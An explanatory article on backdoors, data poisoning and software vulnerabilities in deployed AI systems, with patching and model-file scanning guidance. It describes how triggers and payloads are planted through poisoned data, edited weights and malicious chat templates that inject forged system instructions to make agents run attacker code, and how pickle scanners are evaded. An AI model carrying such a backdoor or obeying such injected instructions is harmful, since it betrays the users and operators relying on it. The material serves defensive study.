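# Finding and removing backdoors and security flaws in deployed AI systems

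## What can be wrong inside a deployed AI system

A deployed AI system is an AI model in real use, together with the programs and machines that run it. Like any computer system, it can contain mistakes. It can also contain sabotage. One kind of sabotage, usually called a backdoor or trojan, is specific to machine learning. It is a behaviour that someone planted in the model and that stays hidden until a chosen condition is met. The search for both kinds of fault lasts as long as the system does, because the software changes, the model gets updates, and outsiders keep finding new weaknesses.

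The three layers of a deployed AI system are its weights, software and hardware. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that a model learned in training and that determine its behaviour. A saved copy of the weights is called a checkpoint. Ordinary software loads the checkpoint and passes users' requests to the model. If the system is an agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks by running commands and using other programs, the software also acts on the model's output. The hardware is mostly specialised chips that do the arithmetic.

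Each layer of an AI system fails in different ways. A chip with a defective circuit may occasionally multiply two numbers incorrectly without raising an error, and the only symptom is that some answers are worse than they should be. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes a software flaw, unrelated to the models' weights, that the firm AIR Security disclosed in September 2026. Marketplaces for coding-agent plugins lock each plugin to a reviewed version. Four major coding agents, from Anthropic, OpenAI, GitHub and Google, looked up the locked version but never checked that the code they received matched it. An attacker could therefore run programs on a developer's machine without the developer clicking on anything.

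An unintended fault in any layer is a defect, and a defect that an attacker can exploit is a vulnerability. The bad chip is perhaps only a defect. The plugin flaw is a vulnerability, and so are the flaws that let attackers into gateways, the programs that stand between a company's applications and the AI models they call. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) examines attacks in which intruders exploited one such gateway, collected passwords and keys, and used the machines they had reached to mine cryptocurrency. A backdoor is deliberate, so it is not a defect in this sense. Backdoors are the characteristic fault of a model's weights, though attackers can plant them in ordinary software too.

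### A backdoor in a small model

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives an example small enough to study in detail. Khilar fine-tuned (further trained) a small open language model to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. Khilar also tampered with part of the training data, so that some questions began with "Quartz ledger:" and their target answers agreed with whatever the user had suggested. The finished model tells a user who suggests Quito that the capital is Lima, unless the question starts with "Quartz ledger:", in which case it answers Quito.

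The phrase is the trigger, the input or condition that switches a backdoor on. Agreeing with the wrong answer is the payload, what the model does once the backdoor is on. A real payload would be more harmful, and a trigger can also be a date, for example.

Two measures describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the payload, and it is close to 1.00 in Khilar's working backdoors. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on its normal task when no trigger is present. In Khilar's backdoored models it is about 0.88, roughly what it would have been without the tampering. The attacker cares about clean accuracy as well as attack success, because a drop in normal performance would make the owner suspicious.

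If a tester who does not know the phrase asks this model a thousand ordinary questions, about 880 of the answers will be right, whether or not the model has a backdoor. Guessing the phrase blindly is impractical. Khilar's model reads text in pieces called tokens, of which it has 49,152, and "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long. There are 49,152⁴, or about 6 × 10¹⁸, possible four-token openings. Trying them all at a million guesses a second would take around 185,000 years, and the tester has no reason to think the trigger is four tokens long. Practical search methods follow clues instead, but they still have to search this very large space.

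The quality of the clues depends on access. Black-box access means only sending inputs and reading outputs, as most paying customers of a commercial model do. White-box access means being able to read the weights and internal activity, as the developer or anyone who downloads an open model can, although reading the weights is far from understanding them. Some white-box methods need no guessing, including Khilar's, which picks out part of the trigger from the weights without running the suspect model.

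### How a backdoor gets in

Training data is the route researchers have studied most. A large language model first learns from an enormous body of text, much of it from the public web (pretraining), and then from smaller, more carefully chosen datasets that turn it into a useful assistant (post-training). Because anybody can publish on the web, an attacker can post documents that link a trigger to a payload and wait for a developer to collect them. Planting a behaviour by tampering with training data is called poisoning.

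*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays nearly constant as models and their training sets grow. Researchers had assumed that the attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would be impractical for the largest models because even a small percentage of their text is a huge amount to write. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to teach the model a harmless behavior, producing gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the output's perplexity, a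 measure of how improbable a stretch of text is, by more than 50.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The 13-billion-weight model was trained on about 260 billion tokens, more than twenty times as many as the smallest model. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training text, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest, but the extra dilution made no visible difference. The team also fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, even as the number of clean ones rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

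This is strong evidence about how backdoors get into a model, but weaker evidence about whether they stay. Gibberish is easy to teach. Further training on clean text slowly weakened another of the team's backdoors, which made a model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive realistic post-training. A year later, Zhang (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, using models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights. Zhang poisoned only the pretraining text, then used clean post-training to turn each model into a command-line agent. The backdoor survived post-training. With poison at 0.1% of the pretraining text, the largest agent ran the attacker's command on about 92% of triggered inputs, and the success rate increased with model size.

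But 0.1% is nearly thirty times the share of the training data that 250 documents made up for the smallest model in the earlier study, and more than six hundred times the share for the largest. Zhang still saw some successes at 0.0005%, though evidently at a much lower rate. So 250 documents is a fair figure for planting a simple behaviour in a freshly pretrained model, but neither study shows that 250 would be enough to hijack a finished agent reliably.

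Most companies never pretrain a model, so the more likely danger for them is a file they download. They start from somebody else's checkpoint or add an adapter, a small file of extra weights that adjusts a model for a particular job. If whoever made the file trained a backdoor into it, the company's system inherits the backdoor. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, Microsoft, November 2026) demonstrates this risk for coding agents and describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead an agent to run an attacker's code.

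An attacker who can modify a model's stored weights can add a backdoor without any training. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons, the small units that make up a network, was enough to turn a capable agent into one with a backdoor. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, reports that the altered agent behaved normally in standard safety evaluations. In one example, a change of date during a routine task triggered the backdoor, and the agent downloaded and ran the attacker's code with whatever permissions it already had. A compromised account or storage system could let an attacker modify the weights, so a model that a company built for itself is also exposed. Microsoft has not seen real attackers use the technique. Its researchers also found that advanced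 AI agents can spot such edits when asked to look. However, reliable detection requires a comparison with the original weights, and even then, according to Microsoft's Dimitris Papailiopoulos, "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe."

An attacker can also add a backdoor without touching the weights, by changing the model's architecture, which specifies the numbers the system multiplies and adds, and in what order. The attacker adds a path through these calculations that affects the output only when the trigger appears. Retraining the weights may not remove such a backdoor, because it isn't stored in them. However, a reviewer can read the architecture and compare it with the published design, so in that respect this route is riskier for the attacker than the others.

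### Why a backdoor is not just another bug

More testing is the usual remedy for bugs, but for the most part it won't deal with backdoors. A bug is wherever the programmer happened to make a mistake, so enough varied testing has a decent chance of hitting it. Someone who plants a backdoor wants the model to pass the tests, and can run the same public benchmarks as the developer and choose a trigger that occurs in none of them. A good score on ordinary tests is therefore evidence that a system has few bugs, but almost no evidence that the model has no backdoor, since a well-made backdoored model would get the same score.

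People are also unlikely to discover the trigger by entering a similar phrase. When Souly and colleagues tested phrases that resembled their trigger, the models mostly behaved normally.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes two dangers in a downloaded model. The first is malicious code in the model's files, for which malware scanners are the first line of defence. The second is that the model has learned what Microsoft calls a "conditional instruction" to behave in a certain way when a particular phrase appears. Such models are also known as sleeper agents, the title of an Anthropic study that deliberately built some. In a program, the instruction would be a line beginning with "if" that a careful reader might find, but in a model it is a pattern among billions of numbers, and nothing distinguishes those numbers from the ones that produce normal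 behaviour. This also makes a model harder to repair, because a programmer can change a faulty line and see that it has changed, whereas nobody can point to the line in a model.

Software flaws are probably more urgent than backdoors. The intruders whom Gund and Maniath describe broke into real systems through ordinary software, while researchers created the November backdoors. A developer with little time should probably patch the gateway first. The case for worrying about backdoors is that agents now hold permissions worth stealing, and a developer would have no ordinary way of noticing a backdoor.

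### What official guidance asks of developers

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary. It uses "shall" for its requirements and "should" for recommendations. Developers and the organisations that operate AI systems shall keep an inventory of their assets (provision 5.1) and re-run evaluations on released models that they intend to use (7.3). Developers shall publish cryptographic hashes (digital fingerprints) of the model components they share, so that recipients can check that the files are genuine (8.1.2). They shall security-test what they release (9.1) and supply patches where possible (11.1).

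The code requires developers to document where their public training data came from, because the discovery of poisoned data is "likely to occur after training (if at all)" (8.2). A developer who hears of a poisoning attack can check these records to see whether the poisoned pages are in the training set, provided that someone wrote down the addresses and dates (8.2.1).

The code recommends but does not require several measures that might reveal a hidden behaviour. These are treating a major update as a new version with new security tests (11.2), analysing logs for unexpected behaviour (12.2), and monitoring a model's internal states (12.3). It does require operators to keep the logs (12.1).

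China's counterpart is the *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. Clause numbers here refer to version 1.0; version 2.0 followed in September 2025. The entry on "defects and backdoors" (3.1.3(a)) mainly covers the software that developers build with, such as interfaces, libraries, toolkits and platforms, which may contain accidental flaws and deliberate backdoors. Backdoors in the model itself come under a separate entry on stealing and tampering (3.1.1(d)), which lists "backdoor injection" among the risks to a model's parameters and structure. Another entry (3.2.1(e)) covers security flaws that pass from a foundation model, a general model that others build on, to the models that developers fine-tune from it.

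The framework's remedies are mostly routine good practice. Developers should test regularly for safety and security (6.1(g)) and make sure commercial versions can be rolled back to an earlier version (6.1(f)), which is useful if the earlier version is sound. For tampering with a model, TC260's table of countermeasures lists only one clause, on secure development standards (4.1.1(b)). Neither the British nor the Chinese document prescribes a method for searching a model's weights for a planted behaviour. The Chinese framework's instruction to track software and hardware flaws and repair them promptly (4.1.3(d)) is easier to follow, at least for software, because public catalogues of known flaws already exist.

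## Tracking known vulnerabilities and patching them

The main public catalogue of software flaws is the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, or CVE, which the non-profit MITRE runs with funding from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Every flaw on the list has a number, such as CVE-2025-32434. Because these flaws are already known, the developer of an AI system only has to identify the ones that apply and fix them. This involves listing every component of the system, checking that list against the catalogue, ranking the matches, patching, retesting, and keeping a way to undo a patch that goes wrong.

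### Listing and matching components

An ordinary software inventory covers libraries (ready-made code that many programs share) and drivers, which let an operating system control hardware such as graphics chips. An AI system's inventory should also cover models, adapters and datasets. For each item, the developer should record the exact version, where it came from and which machines use it, with a hash for every file. The record for a fine-tuned model should also name its base model, so that if someone later finds a backdoor in the base model, the developer can tell which of its own models might have inherited it.

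Tools can generate such a list, which engineers call a software bill of materials. But the list usually covers the components the developer declared, which aren't always the ones running. For example, if an agent installs a plugin during a task, earlier lists won't include it. So it helps to generate the list from the live machines and update it after each release.

Matching a software inventory to vulnerability records is hard, mostly because the same software can have different names. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), the Spanish cybersecurity institute's entry for a flaw in the machine-learning library PyTorch, lists the product as "pytorch". GitLab's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) uses "torch", the name Python developers use to install the library. A scanner that compared names literally could miss the flaw. Poor matching also causes false alarms, as Aubrey Olandt of the software company Red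 Hat pointed out at an online forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July. Olandt recommended putting package URLs in inventories, which are standard identifiers that give a package's source, name and version in a fixed form.

### Severity scores and the National Vulnerability Database

A CVE entry records that a flaw exists, but it can be very short. The US standards agency, NIST, copies the entries into its National Vulnerability Database (NVD), where its analysts have traditionally added a severity score and a machine-readable list of affected products. NIST calls this enrichment, and many scanners depend on it.

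The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and scores of 9.0 and above are critical. An analyst answers a fixed set of questions, such as whether the attack works over a network, whether the attacker needs an account, and how much damage a successful attack would do. A formula turns the answers into a number. The base score doesn't account for whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, or whether an outsider could reach the affected program in a particular company.

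In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to enrich every vulnerability entry it lists. Submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST enriched nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but it received 48,171 new ones. Under the policy NIST (2026) announced on 15 April, analysts enrich only priority entries. According to SC Media, these are flaws in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, flaws that affect federal government software, and flaws in software classified as critical. NIST aims to enrich the exploited ones within one business day. It still lists the others, marked "lowest priority", and has set aside its backlog of unenriched entries from before March 2026. It also no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the organisation that submitted the flaw has already given one.

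The policy is a reasonable way to use limited time, but it can cause scanners to miss vulnerabilities without warning. A scanner that matches an inventory against NIST's product lists won't detect a vulnerability whose entry has no product list. If the entry has no score, a rule such as "alert on anything above 7" may skip it. When an entry does have a score, it may now come only from the company that made the flawed product, which has some reason to prefer a low one.

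AI libraries are probably more exposed to this problem than operating systems, because a serious flaw in a specialised library might meet none of the three criteria. Developers should therefore find out how their scanner handles incomplete entries, and preferably choose one that also reads other databases. They can email NIST to request enrichment of a particular entry, but according to Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026), nobody yet knows how quickly NIST will respond.

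### A worked example: the PyTorch loading flaw

CVE-2025-32434 is a flaw in `torch.load`, the PyTorch function that reads a checkpoint from disk. Some checkpoint formats can carry code as well as numbers, so loading an untrusted file can run malicious code. PyTorch's restricted mode, `weights_only=True`, was supposed to prevent this, and the documentation treated it as safe. In April 2025 Ji'an Zhou reported that a malicious checkpoint loaded in this mode could still run commands on the machine, in a notice that Docker's *CVE-2025-32434* reproduces.

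The flaw affects version 2.5.1 and earlier. Developers running these versions are at risk if they load checkpoints that an outsider could have made or altered, even if they turned on the restricted mode because of the documentation. A company that only sends requests to another organization's hosted model is not directly exposed, though its supplier may be. A scanner with a good inventory would report the affected installations. Without one, somebody has to check the installed version on every machine, including forgotten ones that researchers use for experiments.

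The urgency of the patch depends on how bad an attack would be and how likely it is. For severity, INCIBE lists critical scores of 9.8 under CVSS version 3 and 9.3 under version 4. For likelihood, Docker lists an exploitation-probability score of 0.00225, an estimate of about a 0.2% chance that attackers would exploit the flaw within the next thirty days. That estimate is for the world at large and doesn't account for how a particular system is used. A public service that loads models its users upload should patch the same day, whatever the estimate, but a machine that loads only checkpoints made in-house can probably wait for the next regular release.

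Version 2.6.0 fixed the flaw, and updating to it was the right response in April 2025, but it is no longer enough. The CVE Program's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) records another flaw in the same restricted mode, which lets a malicious checkpoint corrupt the computer's memory and possibly run code. Version 2.10.0 fixed that flaw, and Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists 2.6.0 among the vulnerable versions. A developer who updated to 2.6.0 in 2025 and stopped there is exposed again, and would find out only by repeating the scan. In the meantime, the safest course is to refuse checkpoints from untrusted sources.

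The 2026 flaw has a lower score than the 2025 one, 8.8 according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026), an entry in an open vulnerability database. The reason is a single judgement. In version 3.1 of CVSS the score for flaws like these is an impact term plus an exploitability term, rounded up to one decimal place. Both flaws have the largest possible impact term, 5.87. The exploitability term is

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × U

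where the three constants after 8.22 stand for an attack that works over a network, is easy to carry out and needs no account. U is 0.85 if the attack works without any action by a user and 0.62 if a user has to do something. The term is therefore 3.89 or 2.84, and the total 9.8 or 8.8. Yet both attacks need somebody to load a malicious checkpoint. Anyone who patches in strict order of score would put one flaw ahead of the other because two analysts answered the same question differently.

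After the update, the developer should confirm that the running service is using the new version, since a program keeps the old library in memory until it is restarted. The developer should then load every checkpoint in use once, because version 2.6.0 also made the restricted mode the default, and older checkpoints that contain more than plain weights may fail to load. A new library version can also change the arithmetic slightly, which is a reason to compare the model's answers on a fixed set of inputs before and after the update, and to repeat its safety tests. A patch does not remove an intruder who already has access, so if the machine loaded untrusted checkpoints while it was vulnerable, the developer should look for signs of a break-in and replace any passwords and keys stored there.

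### Whether a model itself can have a CVE

Nobody objects to giving CVE numbers to flaws in PyTorch, which is a program, but people disagree about giving them to flaws in the models it loads. NVIDIA, a chipmaker that also publishes AI software, argues in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* that giving a model a CVE number is nearly always a mistake. Under CVE policy, a vulnerability is a weakness in a product that breaks a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. NVIDIA would ask whether the model has failed at its intended job in a way that breaks such a guarantee, and whether the problem is specific enough to that model for a number to help users find and fix it.

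A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to ignore its restrictions. In NVIDIA's view, a jailbroken model is computing its output exactly as training shaped it to, and most other models have the same weakness. A CVE entry would only repeat that models are open to a known kind of attack, and would offer no patch. NVIDIA compares this to SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a web form. The flaw is not filed against the database, because the fault is in the application that passed the commands along.

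NVIDIA makes one exception, for deliberately poisoned models. A backdoored checkpoint is a specific file with a reproducible fault, and users can delete it. Even here, NVIDIA thinks checking where files came from is often better. The exception seems right and perhaps should go further, since a company that has already downloaded the file needs some way to learn about the backdoor. However, a CVE number would not be enough to find every affected model. Fine-tuning a backdoored model produces a new file with a new hash, so a scanner looking for the original would miss the new file unless the inventory named the base model.

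Other researchers focus on the flaws that NVIDIA's rule excludes. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, observe that software security has a settled procedure for reporting and fixing flaws, while people who find harmful behaviour in a model rely on improvised arrangements. They propose a separate procedure designed for machine learning. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, call for shared reporting systems and protection for outside researchers. Like NVIDIA, these researchers think the CVE list is a poor fit for most model behaviour. But NVIDIA would leave that behaviour to application developers, whereas Cattell and colleagues want it reported to the model's developer, who would then respond.

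The catalogue's contents reflect NVIDIA's rule fairly closely. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri 2025, presented at the AISec workshop) used a group of AI agents to sort about 128,000 CVE entries from 2021 to 2025. About 2,000 entries (1.57%) concerned AI. Of these, about 1,340 (1.05% of all entries) were conventional flaws in the AI supply chain, meaning the software and other components that AI products are built from. Only about 670 (0.52%) involved attacks on AI as such, and even that figure is uncertain. If the agents had wrongly put one in every 200 ordinary entries into that group, the mistakes would account for nearly all of it. Trend Micro's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, which covers 2018 to 2025, reports a similar overall share of AI-related entries, 1.8% (6,086 of 330,239).

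*Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) identified 312,868 security-related discussions on GitHub and Hugging Face, the main sites for sharing code and models, and fewer than 0.1% had a CVE number. Many of these discussions may be questions or duplicates, so the figure doesn't show what share of flaws the CVE catalogue misses. But no other catalogue has filled the gap. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counted 40 public vulnerability entries in the volunteer-run AI Vulnerability Database, all from 2022 and 2023.

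The most developed alternative is FLARE-AI, a reporting system that Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (*FLARE-AI*, 2026) built after comparing 12 existing ones and consulting 49 experts. Among the existing systems, OpenAI's form for security flaws had 7 fields and one of MITRE's had 53. Only three of the 12 accepted anonymous reports. Most asked for little about the model beyond its name, though the same model may behave differently on a website, through a programming interface or inside another company's product. Recipients did not normally pass reports on, so a researcher whose jailbreak worked on a dozen companies' models had to file a dozen reports.

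FLARE-AI accepts reports of any flaw, which Longpre and colleagues define to include unsafe behaviour as well as security holes. The reporter answers a few sorting questions and then sees only the fields that apply, at most 30, of which six are compulsory. The system produces a standard, machine-readable report, and the reporter chooses which developers, security bodies and databases receive it. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) acknowledge in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that when the system opened on 1 July 2026, it was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. The scheme solves the problem of notifying a dozen companies at once, but it does not yet give an ordinary user of a model anything to scan the model against.

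### What AI-driven discovery has done to the workload

In February 2026 an international association of security teams forecast 50,000 new CVE entries for the year. By April Jerry Gamblin, then at Cisco, expected 70,135, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). The year's count reached 100,000 by mid-November, more than double the total for 2025. New entries were arriving at about 174 a day when Gamblin made the forecast and averaged around 375 a day from then until mid-November.

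Much of the increase probably comes from AI models that search code for flaws. In April Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model to the 40 or so members of Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software, after the model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in testing. By June the project had participants in more than a dozen countries. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Anthropic planned to admit many more participants and put more effort into fixing flaws in open-source projects. The increase also has other causes. In April the count was already up 27.9% on the previous year, and more than 500 organisations can now issue CVE numbers. At the July forum Gamblin objected to talk of an apocalypse because CVE is a naming system, and a longer list partly reflects more documentation.

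Relatively few of the new entries are known to have been exploited. Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck put the number at 1,363 of the 100,000, or about 1.4%, in The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). That is a minimum, since some attacks go unnoticed and attackers have had little time to use the newest flaws. Still, the low share is a good reason to start with flaws that attackers are using and that outsiders can reach. Robert Hansen of the firm Rude Evidence made a similar case at the forum, adding that no organisation can fix everything. Chris Nims of the bank Capital One gave the opposite advice, arguing that engineers can spend longer debating whether a flaw is exploitable than fixing it. He said that AI writes many of the fixes and that about 80% of them needed no changes after human review. His approach makes sense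 for a company that can test and release software continuously, but others will have to choose which flaws to fix first.

Open-source maintainers, often volunteers, are under the most strain, and most AI systems depend on their work. Speakers at the forum described long AI-written reports, duplicate reports, and reports of flaws that did not exist. The CVE Program has responded with a six-month trial in which leading AI companies can issue CVE numbers for flaws they find in other people's products. The program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* requires reproducible evidence, human validation and, where feasible, a proposed fix. If the product's maker is in the CVE Program, the AI company must leave the numbering to the maker. Otherwise, the company can publish an entry after 72 hours if nobody else has. That gives a volunteer little time to write and test a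 patch, and a public entry without a patch may help attackers more than users. The rules tell companies to avoid publishing without a patch where they can.

### When the patch causes the failure

In November 2026 a series of outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US aviation authority and the National Security Agency (NSA) within about a week. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes how hurried patching can cause such failures. The clearest case is the NSA's outage, which came as organisations rushed to fix serious flaws that AI had helped find in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said some systems did "not come back up" after patching, and that this had happened at the NSA.

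The evidence is weaker for the other outages. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer, but did not say what the fix was for. The government and the companies found no sign that the outages were connected or that an attacker had caused them. Still, rushed patching could plausibly cause such outages. Yuval Itzchakov, of the security company A Security, told Reuters that emergency patches go into core systems within hours, "often without the full testing cycle". Microsoft alone fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities that month, nearly twenty times as many as a year earlier.

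Waiting to patch is also dangerous. Google has found attackers using language models to identify a flaw from its published patch, then exploiting it on machines that haven't been updated. A compromise is to install an urgent patch on a few machines first, run the tests there, and extend it to the rest within hours or days, depending on how exposed they are. The backup for rolling back an AI system should include the old library versions, checkpoints and settings together, because a checkpoint saved with the new library may not load in the old one. Rolling back also restores the vulnerability, so in the PyTorch case, a developer who had to return to the old version would need to stop the service from accepting outside checkpoints until a working patch was ready.

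## Scanning model files and the software around them

The two PyTorch flaws were dangerous because loading a checkpoint can run code. This is possible because PyTorch adopted the pickle file format for its models. Python programmers use pickle to save almost any kind of object, not just the long list of numbers a checkpoint ought to be.

### Why opening a model file can run code

A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and a small interpreter inside Python follows them when someone loads the file. Most of the instructions are harmless, such as creating a number or putting items in a list. But the object may depend on code from a library, so pickle also has instructions that fetch a function by name and call it. In a normal checkpoint, they might fetch PyTorch's function for rebuilding a block of weights. An attacker can instead make them fetch the function that runs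 operating-system commands, and the attacker's command then runs while the model is loading.

Programmers have known about this danger since at least 2011, but pickle is convenient and remains common. In *PickleBall*, Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) examined Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In March 2025, 44.9% of them contained a pickle file. Those that offered the model only as pickle had more than 400 million downloads a month in total.

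### How well file scanners work

A scanner can inspect a pickle file without running it. It translates the bytes back into instructions, finds the functions that the file would import, and compares their names with a list. A scanner that uses a blocklist flags functions known to be dangerous, while one that uses an allowlist flags everything except the functions that legitimate models need. PyTorch's restricted mode enforces an allowlist during loading.

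Blocklists tend to miss attacks because Python has many functions that can run code indirectly, and an attacker needs only one that the list omits. Allowlists tend to reject harmless models that use an unusual library. Kellas and colleagues measured both problems on 84 malicious and 252 harmless models.

| Tool | Method | Malicious models missed | Harmless models flagged or refused |
|---|---|---|---|
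| ModelScan | Reads the instructions, blocklist | 9 (10.7%) | 16 (6.3%) |
| ModelTracer | Loads the file and watches what it does, blocklist | 40 (47.6%) | 0 |
| PyTorch's restricted mode | Fixed allowlist | 0 | 95 (37.7%) |
| PickleBall | Separate allowlist for each library | 0 | 51 (20.2%) |

ModelTracer's poor result is surprising, since it monitors what the file does. Its blocklist covered running programs and opening network connections, but not reading or changing other files. PickleBall, which Kellas and colleagues built, analyses a library's source code to work out which functions its models need, then allows only those.

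The share of malware that blocklist scanners miss in general may be higher than the measured rates. Researchers' scanners had already found all but two of the sample's malicious models on Hugging Face, so the sample leaves out malware that those scanners missed. PyTorch's restricted mode would probably refuse a smaller share of models in ordinary use than it did in the test, because the team deliberately chose libraries that define their own kinds of model. In a broader sample of 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories, 15.4% contained a model that the restricted mode would refuse.

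Users can end up less safe when the restricted mode refuses to load a model. The language library flair switches the mode off because its own models would not load otherwise. Its users then have to rely on scanners, and Hugging Face's scanner marks some functions in a popular flair model as suspicious. Kellas and colleagues had to read the library's source code to establish that the model was harmless, which few users would do.

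An allowlist that stopped all 84 malicious models can still fail against an adaptive attacker, who knows the detector and designs the file to defeat it. Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) built three new attacks in *ShadowPickle* and tested them against ten scanners and four model hubs. The most effective attack had a 63% evasion rate across the scanners and also got past PyTorch's restricted mode. A clean scan is therefore decent evidence against copied or careless malware, but weak evidence against a skilled attacker.

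Known malicious models are rare. Pradhan and colleagues mention one search that found 91 among about 760,000 models, and another that found 14 among 12,793. On a public hub, even a scanner with a low false-alarm rate will therefore flag many more harmless models than malicious ones.

### What safetensors leaves behind

Avoiding pickle altogether is safer. Hugging Face released the safetensors format in 2022 as a replacement that stores the weights and a description of how to arrange them. The format has no instruction for fetching or calling a function. Its loader also rejects a file with extra bytes after the weights, so an attacker cannot append a program there.

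But some of the other files in a model repository can still do harm. One is the chat template, a short program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model receives. A safetensors model usually has its template in a separate text file. GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers, stores the template inside the model file.

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on 26 November that found five malicious GGUF models with 2,428 downloads. The number of victims may be lower, since one person can download a model several times. Düzgün develops a scanner for these files and so has some stake in the problem, but the cases are specific enough for others to check.

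In one group of models, the template checks the user's input for a trigger phrase and, if it finds one, adds a forged system instruction that tells an agent to download and run a script. Because this backdoor is in the template, a search of the weights would miss it. Another attacker hid a Windows remote-control program after the weights in two GGUF files, where the loading software never reads. Days later the attacker changed the templates so that the models would begin every answer with a command for the user to run, which would unpack and start the hidden program. A check of the templates on the day of upload would have found nothing wrong, which is a good reason to pin downloads to an exact version and check again after any change.

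Custom loading code is a more direct danger. Some models have an unusual architecture and need their own Python code, which the configuration file can point to. Hugging Face's libraries are supposed to run this code only if the user turns on an option called `trust_remote_code`. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a fake Llama model, published on 24 November, that used this route to steal passwords and keys. The theft happened before the library read any weights, so their format made no difference. The same account later published a "model" with no weights, and Hugging Face displayed no warning. The company disabled all 13 of the attacker's repositories that day. JFrog, the security firm that discovered them, found no sign of a real victim.

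Leaving the option off helps only if the library enforces that setting. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, July 2026) reported three CVE entries for Diffusers, a library for running image-generating models. The flaws let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it, despite the safeguard. As with PyTorch's restricted mode, people who had followed the safety advice were still exposed, and a scan of the weights file would not have warned them. The software that loads model files therefore needs patching even when the files themselves are safe.

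Safetensors also does nothing about the behaviour of the weights. A backdoored model fits into the format as easily as a clean one.

### Miasma: malicious packages with valid signatures

Few developers can read the code of every library they install, so many rely on signatures. Like a hash, a signature can show whether a file has changed, but it also ties the file to an identity. Signing used to require a secret key that lasted for years, and according to Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026), most teams found keys so troublesome that they signed nothing.

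Sigstore, a public signing service, removes the need for a long-lived signing key. When an automated job on GitHub builds a package, GitHub gives it a temporary token that proves the job's identity. Sigstore checks the token and issues a certificate that is valid for minutes. The job then signs the package together with its provenance, a record of the package's origin that includes the source repository and the exact version of the code.

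In June 2026 a worm (malware that spreads itself) called Miasma got into packages with valid provenance. Red Hat established in *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) that the attacker had used a malicious extension for the editor VS Code to take over a GitHub account with access to Red Hat's code. On 1 June the attacker used the account to publish altered versions of 32 JavaScript packages, which together averaged about 80,000 downloads a week, according to SANS Internet Storm Center. During installation, each altered package ran a script that stole passwords and keys. Red Hat found no altered code in its products.

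BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) explains how the packages got valid signatures. Red Hat published them through npm, the main registry for JavaScript. Npm checked that each release came from the right organisation and repository, and from a build script with the right filename. It did not check which branch, or parallel version of the code, the release came from. Red Hat required review for changes to its main branch. The attacker instead made temporary branches and put a build script with the expected filename on each. In the nine cases BoostSecurity recovered, these branches lasted between 1 and 73 seconds. BoostSecurity inferred Red Hat's settings from the attack's success.

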